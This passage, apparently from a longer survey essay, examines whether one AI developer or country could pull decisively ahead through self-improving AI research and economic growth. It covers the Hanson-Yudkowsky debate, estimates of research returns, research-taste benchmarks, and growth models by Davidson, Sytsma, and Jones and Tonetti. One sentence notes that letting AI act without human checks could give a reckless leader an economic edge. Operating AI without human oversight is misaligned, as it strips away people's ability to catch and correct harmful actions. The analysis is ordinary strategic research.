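dB/dt = B² + δ(A − B)

The leader's proportional lead then shrinks while B is below δ and grows once B is above it. If δ is 5 a year, copying alone would halve the gap about every seven weeks. The lead falls from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent by the time the follower reaches 5, then grows again. At t = 0.9 the leader is at 110 and the follower at 100, whereas without copying the follower would have been at 10. If δ is 20, the two are almost level at that point. Copying can therefore offset even very strong feedback for a while, but if research keeps accelerating and the speed of copying is fixed, the lead eventually grows again.

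### What Hanson, Yudkowsky and Bostrom disagree about

The winner-take-all case in Bostrom's 2014 book combines a high p with a low δ. Hanson had already argued against this kind of takeoff in 2008, in a long exchange of blog posts with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that became the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. It owns a set of tools useful for improving one another, keeps the improvements to itself, and plans to emerge with costs so low that it can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance of working.

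The closest real case Hanson knew of a self-improving project was Douglas Engelbart's. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team had anticipated the future of computing in detail, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that a few more insights would have saved it. He thought effective tools also need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

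Hanson made the same argument about intelligence in a 2014 reply to Bostrom's book. In his view, intelligence is the ability to do many mental tasks well, and it comes from having many good modules, or specialised parts. He argued that a system much better than the rest of the world at innovation would need better versions of thousands of modules, more than even a project the size of the Manhattan Project could invent. Hanson had spent nine years as an AI researcher and had never seen one reasonable overall design do hugely better than another. He wrote that someone in the year 1000 who had heard that industry was coming might have pictured a blacksmith forging an industry by himself and using it to command a city.

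Hanson also questioned why the feedback would favour one project. Better software makes it easier to write more software, but outsiders also have software, and if they benefit almost as much, everyone speeds up together. A project can isolate itself to keep others from building on its work, but then it gives up the revenue it could have spent on growing.

Yudkowsky thought that a few deep insights could matter far more than many small ones. He also thought Engelbart's loop was too weak to be a fair test, because better software did not give Engelbart's engineers better brains, whereas an AI that improved its own design would be better at finding the next improvement. He used "recursivity" to mean the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work, and thought it explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Hanson drew a different lesson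 from human evolution, arguing that human mental modules differ little from those of other primates, but that the differences let people pass innovations on to one another.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how much AI projects would share. Hanson listed conditions that affect how far the leader gets ahead of its competitors. Leaked information and common standards narrow the gap, while designs that depend on a few crucial choices widen it. He thought farming and industry had spread more evenly than earlier breakthroughs mainly because information had come to leak more easily. Yudkowsky accepted the list but expected AI projects to share less than Engelbart had with his fellow scientists, because the projects would have different values and might see themselves as racing for a single large prize. He also expected very different designs to produce larger gaps between competitors.

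Yudkowsky later cited AlphaGo Zero as evidence for large jumps in AI. This 2017 program from Google DeepMind learned the board game Go without studying human games and surpassed its predecessors. Hanson replied that one large advance, like one large earthquake, is weak evidence of how often such events happen, though two in a row would be stronger evidence. He proposed checking citations, which are distributed among papers in nearly the same way in most fields. If a few large advances accounted for an unusually large share of progress in AI, a few AI papers should have an unusually large share of the field's citations. He conceded that the test would fail if citations reflected only a discovery's rank within its field and not its size.

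AI has since developed in a way that neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky described. A single training process now gives one network skills in programming, law and mathematics, which fits poorly with Hanson's picture of thousands of modules that each need separate work. Hanson also thought that cheaper hardware drove most progress in software, whereas Anthropic attributes much of the recent progress in AI to better algorithms. But the leading developers are large companies that spend billions of dollars, and rivals have matched their advances within months, much as Hanson expected. No small team has far outpaced everyone else. Yudkowsky could still be right, because his argument is about what happens once AI systems do most of the research on improving AI.

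### A decisive lead without a sudden takeoff

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project, argued in 2019 that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even if AI improved gradually. He reasoned that a country thirty years ahead of the rest of the world in the industrial age could have had such an advantage. If AI makes technology advance ten times as fast, a three-year lead equals that thirty-year lead, and at a hundred times as fast, about four months is enough.

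His argument also weakens Hanson's claim that a project must innovate faster than the rest of the world to overtake it. Suppose outsiders publish 20 useful improvements a year, while the leader finds 5 and keeps them secret. The leader can use all 25, so its lead grows by 5 a year even though outsiders find four times as many. The outsiders can't easily respond by keeping their own work secret, because a coalition that includes much of the world economy would find it hard to stop every leak.

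Christiano, who had doubted that an AI company could seize the world's resources, objected that secrecy costs money. Other companies sell the use of their inventions and spend the revenue on developing more, so a project that refused to sell would end up with fewer inventions than its ordinary competitors. If its technology were good enough to overcome that disadvantage, it could take over most of the economy just by selling products. He agreed that a major world power might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily.

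Kokotajlo replied that wealthy owners can fund a laboratory for years while it loses money, as Google did with DeepMind. But this is harder if the economy is growing very fast, because an investor who could afford the leading project one year might be relatively poor three years later. Kokotajlo agreed, and suggested that a government could avoid the problem by taxing the whole economy to pay for a secret project.

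Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, pointed out that an AI company could earn revenue without giving up its secrets by selling services, just as Google sells advertising on its search engine without publishing its algorithms. This answers much of Christiano's objection, as long as customers can't learn the secrets by using the service.

The argument then depends on whether copying gets faster too. In the industrial age, a competitor had thirty years to understand a stolen design. A laboratory that stole a leader's code might have only a few months to learn to use it as well as the leader could, though AI could help by automatically testing and adapting the code. If δ rises as quickly as the pace of research, a gradual takeoff gives the leader little extra time, but the leader gains a great deal if human negotiations, hiring and espionage still take as long as they do now.

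### Whether progress feeds on itself strongly enough

Recent estimates of p use a standard model of research, in which the rate of progress is proportional to

L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, and β is larger the faster ideas get harder to find. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and A measures how efficiently it uses them. Doubling A then doubles the number of automated researchers, so L is proportional to A. The exponent on A becomes 1 + λ − β, which means that p in the growth law equals λ − β. Many authors instead report the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, which is above 1 exactly when p is above 0.

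Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, rely mainly on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who put r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed the research, AI progress would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half of full automation.

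A value of r just above 1 is enough for acceleration, but not to turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. The table shows how an initial lead of 10 per cent changes if the follower copies nothing. The rows for r assume that researchers never duplicate work, which gives the highest possible p for each value of r.

| Strength of feedback | p | Lead when the leader reaches 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress slows down | −0.5 | 0.3% |
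| Steady percentage growth | 0 | 10% |
| r = 1.2 | 0.17 | 34% |
| r = 1.9 | 0.47 | 5 times the follower's level |
| The earlier example | 1 | 92 times the follower's level |

At the lower estimate, the leader becomes about 900 times as efficient but ends up only a third ahead. Modest copying would erase a lead that grew so slowly. A local takeoff therefore requires either a p well above 0 or a large initial lead.

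The estimates of r also assume that AI has already taken over all the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked whether the feedback is strong enough at present. They found that tripling the efficiency of AI algorithms adds about 7 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In recent years, algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year. To keep up that pace without more people or chips, each 7-point gain would have to roughly triple research effort, an increase of about 15 per cent per point.

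The current figure seems to be below the threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's engineers estimated that using AI made them four times as productive. If the whole increase came from those 16 points, each point added 9 per cent. To reach the threshold, productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold estimate is too high, because it comes from the engineers' own impressions. However, the 9 per cent is an average over the whole period, and the most recent points probably added more than the first ones. The researchers conclude that the feedback isn't yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger.

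Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to treating research labour as a single quantity. The standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from how efficiently it does them, and finds that both have to improve fast enough. In this model, automating half of the tasks raises research output at most sixfold, however many copies of the AI there are, because people still have to do the other half. But if AI can do nearly every task and doesn't become more efficient, the same chips have to cover more and more work.

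In Tadepalli's central estimate, each doubling of total research effort makes AI 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the factor of two needed to sustain the pace. The share of tasks that AI can do grows much faster than it needs to. When Tadepalli varied the assumptions across the range of published evidence, progress became self-sustaining in 49 per cent of simulations. This figure depends on how he chose the ranges, so it isn't a forecast. The rate of efficiency progress mattered more than everything else combined. Self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 85 per cent of the simulations in the fastest fifth for that rate and in none of those in the slowest fifth.

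*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models other sectors as well as software. Progress in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. In a simulation that assumes AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the research in other sectors, growth becomes infinite within six years. The role of other sectors lends some support to Hanson's view, however. If a project depends on better chips and on income from the wider economy, outsiders supply part of its feedback loop. Chip suppliers can sell the same improved chips to its rivals, and the project would lose the outside income if it isolated itself.

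Cunningham and colleagues describe two ways in which acceleration could stop early. AI might improve only one part of the development process, leaving the other parts to limit overall progress. For example, if the software that runs calculations on a chip is already 50 per cent efficient, further work on it can at most double its speed. AI might also get much better at tasks with answers a computer can check, such as optimising code, without improving much at most other work. A project could then be far ahead at improving algorithms but only slightly ahead in the abilities it would need to dominate others.

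### Chips, experiments and research taste

Automated researchers still need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10 per cent for the final training of its models. Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, one developer's chips could support the equivalent of millions of top researchers. But their experiments would need the same chips.

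It is unclear how large the experiments have to be. Suppose that a developer has enough chips to run 100 tests, each using 1 per cent as much computing power as its largest training run. If the largest run grows tenfold and a useful test has to grow with it, the same chips can run only 10 tests. Extra researchers would then produce more ideas than the developer could test. If small tests still predict what works at full scale, the developer can keep running 100. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well labour can replace computing power in AI research, but the answer depended on which of these assumptions they used. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest runs. Training is also slow, since the largest runs can take three months or more.

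A shortage of chips for experiments would slow self-improvement at every laboratory and make a lead depend more on who owns the most chips. But a developer could make up for some of the shortage by choosing better experiments, a skill researchers call taste.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill separately from coding ability, using eight AI research problems such as selecting training data and predicting human preferences. An AI model or a human expert proposed each experiment and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent always did the programming. Each attempt could use one high-end chip for up to 40 hours. At least two of the 24 recruited experts attempted each problem, and the best human attempt was the standard.

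The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, at about a thirtieth of the cost. It needed roughly 17 hours of computing to match what the best expert achieved in 40. The efficiency of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since. When Jaffe and Sherburn put that trend into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the estimated chance that better taste alone could cause runaway progress rose from 51 to 88 per cent.

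The models' final results improved much more slowly, doubling relative to the expert's final score only every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no acceleration. Both findings can be true if an expert's last 20 hours of work bring only a small improvement, because a slightly better researcher could then match the expert's score in half the time without getting much further by the end. The problems also had clear scores and quick feedback, which made them easier than deciding what a laboratory should work on next year.

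The evidence on choosing research directions is weaker. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals written by AI agents with papers that people went on to publish. The agents matched human choices of approach only 18 per cent as well as human researchers matched one another. Using up to 17 times as many agents didn't bring them close to the human level. But the test measures agreement with human researchers, so a good idea that nobody else had would score low.

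Claude Opus 5.5 can't by itself give Anthropic a local takeoff, because Anthropic sells access to it. As Hanson's argument suggests, rivals that buy access can also benefit from the model's research taste. A leader would have an advantage only if it kept a better model for itself or had more chips for running experiments.

### Sharing between laboratories

Most of the work on p treats AI research as a single project, so it can show that progress will accelerate but not who gets ahead. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models several laboratories that learn from one another. For each laboratory, it calculates the ratio of the extra research that an improvement makes possible to the amount by which further progress gets harder. The effects of small improvements grow over successive rounds of development if this ratio is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

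Sharing improvements can raise the ratio for a group of laboratories above 1 even when no laboratory would reach 1 alone. Suppose that two laboratories each have a ratio of 0.6 alone and gain another 0.5 from the other's improvements. An improvement that both have then has a ratio of 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 and grows, while a difference between them has a ratio of 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 and quickly disappears. The field accelerates, but no laboratory pulls far ahead. If each laboratory instead has a ratio of 1.2 alone and gains only 0.05 from the other, the difference has a ratio of 1.2 − 0.05 = 1.15 and also grows, so a small lead can turn into a local takeoff.

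Burtsev's simulations follow the same pattern. The gaps between three secretive laboratories gradually widen, while three that share a lot accelerate together and get from human-level AI to superintelligence in under three years, compared with about six for the secretive ones. He chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism, so the dates have little value as forecasts.

Market evidence suggests that a lot of knowledge still passes between developers. Chinese laboratories trail American ones by only about half as long as IFP would expect from the Chinese laboratories' shortage of chips. Copying probably explains much of why the lag is shorter than expected, though many other things affect it too. Nobody has measured how much the leading American laboratories learn from one another, or how that compares with what each gains from its own AI.

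AI developers are rapidly increasing their use of AI in their own work. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's approved code by May 2026. Between March and August, the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. These figures measure AI use, and a company can automate a lot of routine work without speeding up its research much.

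Developers use new systems internally before they sell them, and Anthropic kept models of the Claude Mythos class off general sale for about two months. At today's pace, such a delay gives a developer two months of research with a better tool. If AI made research ten times as fast, the same delay would yield twenty months of progress at today's pace. Keeping the model private would also protect the leader from distillation, though followers could still hire its staff or steal its code.

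A developer can use its best model privately for research and still earn some revenue by selling an older one, which weakens Hanson's argument that isolation deprives a project of money. But a competitor that releases a better model can take customers whose payments the developer needs to buy chips. The developer would face less pressure to release its best model if it were so far ahead that even its older model was the best on sale.

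Outsiders might not notice such a lead. Chan and colleagues found that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or don't specify what they must report. They suggest requiring developers to disclose how much of their research AI does and how fast their algorithms are improving. Those figures could reveal a growing private lead even when public rankings showed several companies a few weeks apart.

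## Whether a lead can become most of the world economy

Even a developer with a large private lead would lead only in AI. Most of what the world produces is food, buildings, transport, health care and other things that need land, machines and people as well as intelligence. To produce most of the world's output, the developer would have to keep growing faster than everyone else across the whole economy until the rest of the world was small by comparison.

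### Why the largest economy might grow fastest

A country, like an AI developer, pulls further ahead only if its growth speeds up as it gets larger. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that growth did speed up for most of history. More output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and the ideas raised output again. World output growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 per cent a year, but only a few hundred more to reach 3 per cent. Around 1880, people in the richest countries began to have fewer children as they got richer. This broke the feedback loop, and income per person there has since grown steadily at about 2 per cent a year. AI that could replace workers would restore the loop, because an economy could turn its output into more AI workers. Davidson defines explosive growth as more than 30 per cent a year, and considers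 it plausible but far from certain by 2100.

Trammell and Korinek reviewed economists' work on the automation of nearly all jobs. They found that fully automating production, so that machines build more machines, would be enough to raise growth dramatically. Automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it alone.

Four years later Davidson applied the argument to rivalry between countries in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). As with self-improving AI, a fixed lead in time becomes an ever larger lead in size. If two economies both grow at 3 per cent a year and one is 50 per cent larger, it is 14 years ahead. If it is still 14 years ahead when both are doubling every two years, it will be 128 times as large as the other. Davidson calls the essay speculative and leaves aside whether other countries would use force to prevent this.

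### Trade and supply chains

The example treats each country as a closed economy, but countries that trade grow together. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading, the rest of the world would form a larger economy and outgrow it. It couldn't easily bargain its way to a majority by threatening to stop trading either, because it would fall behind if it carried out the threat. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest.

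He thinks AI could take the United States past that point. Britain's share of world output rose from 1 per cent in 1500 to 8 per cent in 1900. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, it would rise from a third of the rest of the world's output to eight thirds, or a little over 70 per cent of the world total. The same relative growth would take China's share from 20 per cent to two thirds.

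The analogy with Britain is loose, because Britain's rise took four centuries and at the end of it Britain could still trade with a world whose economy was nearly twelve times the size of its own. A country that already produced a quarter of world output would run out of outside customers and suppliers much sooner. An alliance wouldn't need to increase its share as much, since by Davidson's figures the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together already produce just over half of world output.

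But no country makes everything it needs. Making the most advanced chips requires machines from one Dutch company, ASML, and many other steps carried out around the world. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts output everywhere to a third of its former level. A leader with 60 per cent of world output would keep that share, and if its economy doubled every year, it would return to its former output in about 19 months. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get terms that let it keep pulling ahead.

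The losses might not be equal, however. If the leader's output fell by two-thirds, from 60 to 20, while the rest of the world's fell by half, from 40 to 20, the leader would lose its majority. The leader therefore needs to depend on others no more than they depend on it, which is a stricter condition than having more than half of world output.

### How technology spreads between countries

Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection. A country at the frontier has to discover new technologies, while those behind can copy them. Copying let Japan, South Korea and later China grow much faster than the United States for decades. AI may be especially easy to copy. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, it published a graph showing that the model did better when it used more computing power to answer a question, and Davidson believes the graph alone made similar models much easier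 to build. Rivals can also buy a robot or a phone and take it apart to see how it is made.

The leading country's own companies would do much of the work of spreading AI abroad. AI would supply plenty of intellectual work, but most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are outside the United States. An American AI company could earn a lot by showing workers in Germany how to make robots in existing factories. Those robots could then build more robots there. If several AI companies competed for the business, the German manufacturers might keep most of the gains, whereas a single AI company could charge a monopoly price and take most of them. Either way, the output would be produced in Germany, where the government could tax it.

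To prevent this, the American government would have to ban sales that made its own companies and citizens richer. Davidson thinks this would take a large, well-coordinated effort, and that excluding other democracies would offend many Americans. He suggests a government might try anyway if a small group had seized power in a coup, wanted dominance for its own sake, and could use obedient AI systems to enforce the bans. More probably, the United States and its allies might extend their current chip export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries, or a bloc led by China might do the same to the United States and its allies.

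As with rival laboratories, the result depends on whether copying speeds up as much as invention does. Engineers with AI as good as the inventor's could copy much faster than engineers without it. A leader that sells its best AI abroad therefore gives buyers the means to copy everything else it makes, but keeping the AI at home would mean giving up most of the income. Davidson remains unsure whether diffusion would stop an American-led bloc from reaching 90 per cent of world output.

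Allies would also have to trust one another. If 100 people each controlled an equal part of the economy, and 51 of them formed a bloc and outgrew the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold an alliance together, and that a single country has a government to stop part of it from breaking away. An ideology such as democracy might explain why the allies exclude dictatorships, but it is a weaker guarantee that they would keep a small ally whose output they no longer need.

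### Space, and a single company

A country could also outgrow the others by taking resources that nobody yet owns. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever captured the rest would have a much larger economy. This wouldn't by itself turn a modest lead into dominance, because a country with 60 per cent of world output might get only 60 per cent of the new resources, especially if other countries anticipated the expansion.

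Resources in space could make a temporary lead permanent, though. Suppose a country reaches 90 per cent of world output through better technology. Technology presumably has limits, and once the leader reaches them the others can catch up. But if the leader has claimed 90 per cent of the solar system by then, the others will have only a tenth of the resources, even with equal technology. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that its two-country race ends when either country reaches the final milestone, so any later catching up is irrelevant. A scramble for space is one way a real race could end like that.

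Davidson also asks whether one company could outgrow the world. It would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, which it might get by automating its research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's AI chips. That would give it nearly all the world's intellectual labour, but it would still need more physical capital, such as factories and machines, than everyone else combined. The world has about $400 trillion of it. A company that acquired $1 trillion of physical capital and had nine months before rivals caught up would have to double its stock every month, which would bring it to $512 trillion. If the stock doubled once a year, it would reach only $1.7 trillion in those nine months.

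Davidson expected a doubling time of about a year just after AGI arrives. He later added that the calculation should start after AI has finished rapidly improving its own software, when much faster doubling is more plausible. A company could also refuse sales that would leak its technology, which would be harder for a country of competing firms. He still thinks the outcome is unlikely, because the company would need the monopoly, the self-replicating machines and a government that left it alone.

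### Decisive economic advantage

A leader can leave one particular rival behind without producing half of world output. In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) examines when a gap between two competing economies grows by itself. The leader has a decisive economic advantage when feedback between AI capability, AI use and investment widens the gap in productivity and income, and the follower can't afford any response that would restore the balance in time to matter. The direction of the gap matters more than its size, so a country 5 per cent ahead may have the advantage, while one twice as rich as its rival lacks it if the rival is catching up. The advantage doesn't include the power to coerce anyone, and a large shock could still end it.

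Diffusion and imitation wore away past leads, including Britain's monopoly of machinery and America's dominance of semiconductors, according to RAND's newsletter summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage*. The summary also says that a country can match a rival's AI models without matching its income, because it may use them much less. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, similarly notes that AGI would make a country richer only if it did valuable work more cheaply than the alternatives.

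Sytsma's model therefore follows several gaps at once: x in the quality of technology, z in how widely each economy uses AI, h in hardware, k in other capital and y in income per person. Each is the logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's, so 0 means equality and 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much. Once any initial head start has faded, three of them change each year by

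x: a₁x + b × min(z, h)

z: a₂z + cx − τ × max(z − h, 0)

h: a₃h + μy

The coefficients a₁, a₂ and a₃ describe how each gap affects its own growth. Each is negative if copying and catch-up investment close the corresponding gap. A positive a₁ means that better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster than the follower can, which is Sytsma's version of an intelligence explosion. The coefficient b measures how much an economy learns from using AI, c measures how much improvements in technology increase AI use, and μ measures how much extra income goes into hardware. The coefficient τ limits the leader if it wants to use more AI than its hardware can run.

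The income gap is

y = αk + (1 − α)(x + z)

where α, the share of income that goes to capital, is 0.3. If the leader's technology becomes twice as good, its income rises at once by 62 per cent relative to the follower's. It reaches double only after investors have built the extra factories and offices that the better technology makes worthwhile. The model has four cases, depending on how quickly they do so and whether hardware is scarce.

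| | Enough hardware | Too little hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Capital adjusts quickly | The lead grows if learning and wider use outweigh copying | The lead grows if extra income buys hardware fast enough |
| Capital adjusts slowly | The same condition applies, but incomes diverge later | Hardware, learning and delayed investment jointly decide the outcome |

With enough hardware, the lead fades only if

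a₁ + a₂ < 0 and a₁a₂ > bc

Suppose a₁ and a₂ are both −0.2, and x and z are both 1. Copying takes 0.2 off each gap in a year. If b and c are 0.1, feedback adds back only 0.1, so the gaps shrink. If b and c are 0.3, feedback adds 0.3 and the gaps grow, even though technology keeps leaking to the follower. Sytsma calls this loop a development flywheel. It doesn't require an intelligence explosion, since the gaps can grow even when a₁ is negative.

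A hardware shortage breaks the flywheel, but it can still protect the leader if the leader can outspend its rival on chips. In this second loop, the leader spends its extra income on chips, uses more AI, learns from it and earns still more. If capital adjusts quickly, the lead then grows when bμ > a₁(a₃ + μ). In the same example, with b at 0.3 and a₃ also at −0.2, the lead fades if μ is 0.05 and grows if μ is 0.1.

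### What the simulations found

Nobody knows most of these coefficients, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. Half the runs used quick capital adjustment and half slow, and the leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. The lead eventually faded in 21 per cent of the runs. It grew in the other 79 per cent, and in 51 per cent the leader became at least a hundred times as rich per person as the follower within 20 years. To do that, the leader must grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. In the runs where the lead grew more slowly, the leader was on average only 30 per cent richer after 20 years.

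A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often leads faded. When capital adjusted quickly, 46 per cent of runs reached a hundredfold gap with a three-month head start, and 62 per cent did with a two-year head start.

Of the 2,024 runs with a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96 per cent) included an intelligence explosion. Reinvestment in hardware drove another 80, and the development flywheel only 2. Flywheels are rare partly because an economy that keeps using more AI eventually runs short of hardware, after which reinvestment takes over. Gaps driven by an intelligence explosion took an average of about ten years to reach a hundredfold, and the others usually took longer.

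These percentages depend on the range of values Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. Sytsma drew a₁ evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, which made it positive in about five runs out of eight. A positive a₁ always makes the lead grow in this model, so roughly 2,500 runs diverged by assumption. Of the other 1,500, about 650 also diverged, but only 82 reached a hundredfold gap. An economy can therefore pull away without an intelligence explosion, but with the values Sytsma tried, it seldom pulled away fast enough to dominate within 20 years.

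The upper limit of 0.5 comes from a rough calculation. Sytsma supposes that automating AI research makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress matters to the wider economy, and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader after others copy it. The last figure is an assumption about diffusion, which Davidson was unsure about. The ranges for b and c run from 0 to 1 because no evidence exists to narrow them.

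In the model, copying is also proportional to the gap, however large the gap becomes. Sytsma notes that if copying grew faster than the gap, a lead that grows without limit in the model could settle at a very large but finite size. The two economies also don't trade goods or AI services, although in Davidson's account such trade is the main way technology spreads.

### When intervention comes late

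Sytsma next took the runs that had reached a hundredfold gap and let the follower respond once the leader was five times as rich. Under "full-stack denial" the follower restricts the leader's chips, infrastructure and research. Under "ecosystem containment" it tries to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table shows how often each policy prevented a hundredfold gap by year 20.

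| Policy | Strength | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3% | 30% |
| | Medium | 6% | 68% |
| | Strong | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 10% |
| | Medium | 0.6% | 15% |
| | Strong | 0.8% | 19% |

Even strong denial usually failed to stop an intelligence explosion from producing the hundredfold gap, and when it failed, it delayed the gap by only 1.3 years on average. The policies mostly weaken learning, use and investment, while the leader's technology continues to improve itself. Strong denial that began much earlier prevented about a quarter of these gaps. Without an explosion, strong denial worked almost as well late as early, which is hard to reconcile with Sytsma's general conclusion that timing matters more than strength.

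The figures probably overstate how well the follower would do. Sytsma changes the coefficients without asking how a country with a fifth of its rival's income per person would enforce the change. The follower would have to control something the leader needed and couldn't replace, as the Netherlands does with ASML's machines. Even then, the leader could retaliate.

### Weak links

Davidson's feedback loop and Sytsma's main model both depend on AI that can replace people in practically all work. Many economists doubt that this will happen soon, and argue that the tasks AI can't do, which they call weak links, will hold back everything else. If AI produced perfect house designs for free, builders could still build only as many houses as their crews had time for. According to the summary in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Aghion, Jones and Jones found in 2017 that automating the production of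 ideas could in principle make growth explode, but that the sectors hardest to improve would limit it in practice.

Computers are the main precedent. Conversable Economist's *growth effects of ai modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones's observation that a desktop machine has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s. Yet American growth has stayed near 2 per cent a year. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) points out that a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

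Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, put a number on the limit. Let s be the share of the economy's costs that goes on certain tasks, and suppose that machines become infinitely good at them while everything else stays the same. Total output is then multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

The exponent depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. At that value, infinitely productive software would raise output by less than 1 per cent, because software is only about 2 per cent of the American economy. Making all intellectual work infinitely productive, which they put at a third of the economy, would raise output by less than a fifth. If σ were 0.75, the same change to intellectual work would more than triple output.

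"Everything else stays the same" is a strong assumption, because it means that the workers and equipment AI displaces stay idle. If all of them moved to the remaining tasks and were as productive there as those already doing them, the exponent would become 1/(1 − σ). The table shows how much the United States' share of world output would rise from its present quarter under each assumption, with σ at 0.3 and no automation in other countries.

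| Share of the American economy automated | Displaced workers and equipment stay idle | They all move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A third | 28% of world output | 37% |
| 95 per cent | 55% | 96% |

Automating all intellectual work would leave the United States well short of Davidson's threshold of one half in either column. Automating 95 per cent of the economy would take it past the threshold, even with some weak links remaining. The right-hand column is an upper limit because workers can't switch occupations immediately, for example from accountant to electrician.

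Sytsma also tested the case where AI is an imperfect substitute for people, and concluded that a decisive economic advantage could still occur. As AI becomes more common, extra AI labour again raises effective labour almost in proportion. But this is true only if σ, the elasticity of substitution between AI and human labour, is above 1, and weak links require it to be below 1. Suppose the leader has 100 units of AI labour for each worker and the follower has 10. The leader then has 9.2 times as much effective labour if AI and people are perfect substitutes, and 7 times as much if σ is 2. If σ is 0.3, the leader's advantage is only 0.2 per cent, because both countries already have more AI labour than their human workers can complement. Sytsma's conclusion therefore doesn't answer the objection from weak links.

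But the σ in that comparison describes people and AI as a whole. In Jones and Tonetti's model, AI can fully replace people in a given task, and the number of such tasks grows. They estimate that if no further tasks had been automated after 1950, at least 87 per cent of productivity growth in American private business since then would have disappeared, even with better machines for the tasks already automated.

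Jones and Tonetti's forecasts depend on how fast machines take over the remaining tasks. If automation continues at its historical pace, income per person in 2060 will be only 13 per cent above its present trend. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 per cent a year by 2030, and income becomes infinite before 2060 once AI can do every task. But if people always have to do 3 per cent of the tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5 per cent a year. These forecasts rest on shaky data, since Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when, a measurement they call heroic. Halving the measured pace cuts their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

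The disagreement is mostly about speed and completeness. Davidson and colleagues, whose simulation reached infinite growth within six years, found that bottlenecks don't prevent this if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. Jones accepts that growth could accelerate, but only after AI has removed the vast majority of weak links. The last weak link might be checking the AI's work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that even if AI does 99 per cent of the work, the remaining 1 per cent, essential human oversight, will limit growth. A country could partly remove that limit by letting AI act unchecked, so a reckless leader would have an economic advantage over a careful one until something went wrong.

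Weak links also affect who receives the income. When σ is below 1, the price of an abundant service falls faster than its quantity rises, so people spend less on it in total. If house designs cost nothing, buyers' money goes to the building crews, wherever they live. A country whose lead is only in intellectual work could therefore make the world richer without gaining much of global income. It would gain more if one company controlled the AI and kept its price high, or if the country's robots could also build the houses.

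## How large one organisation can grow

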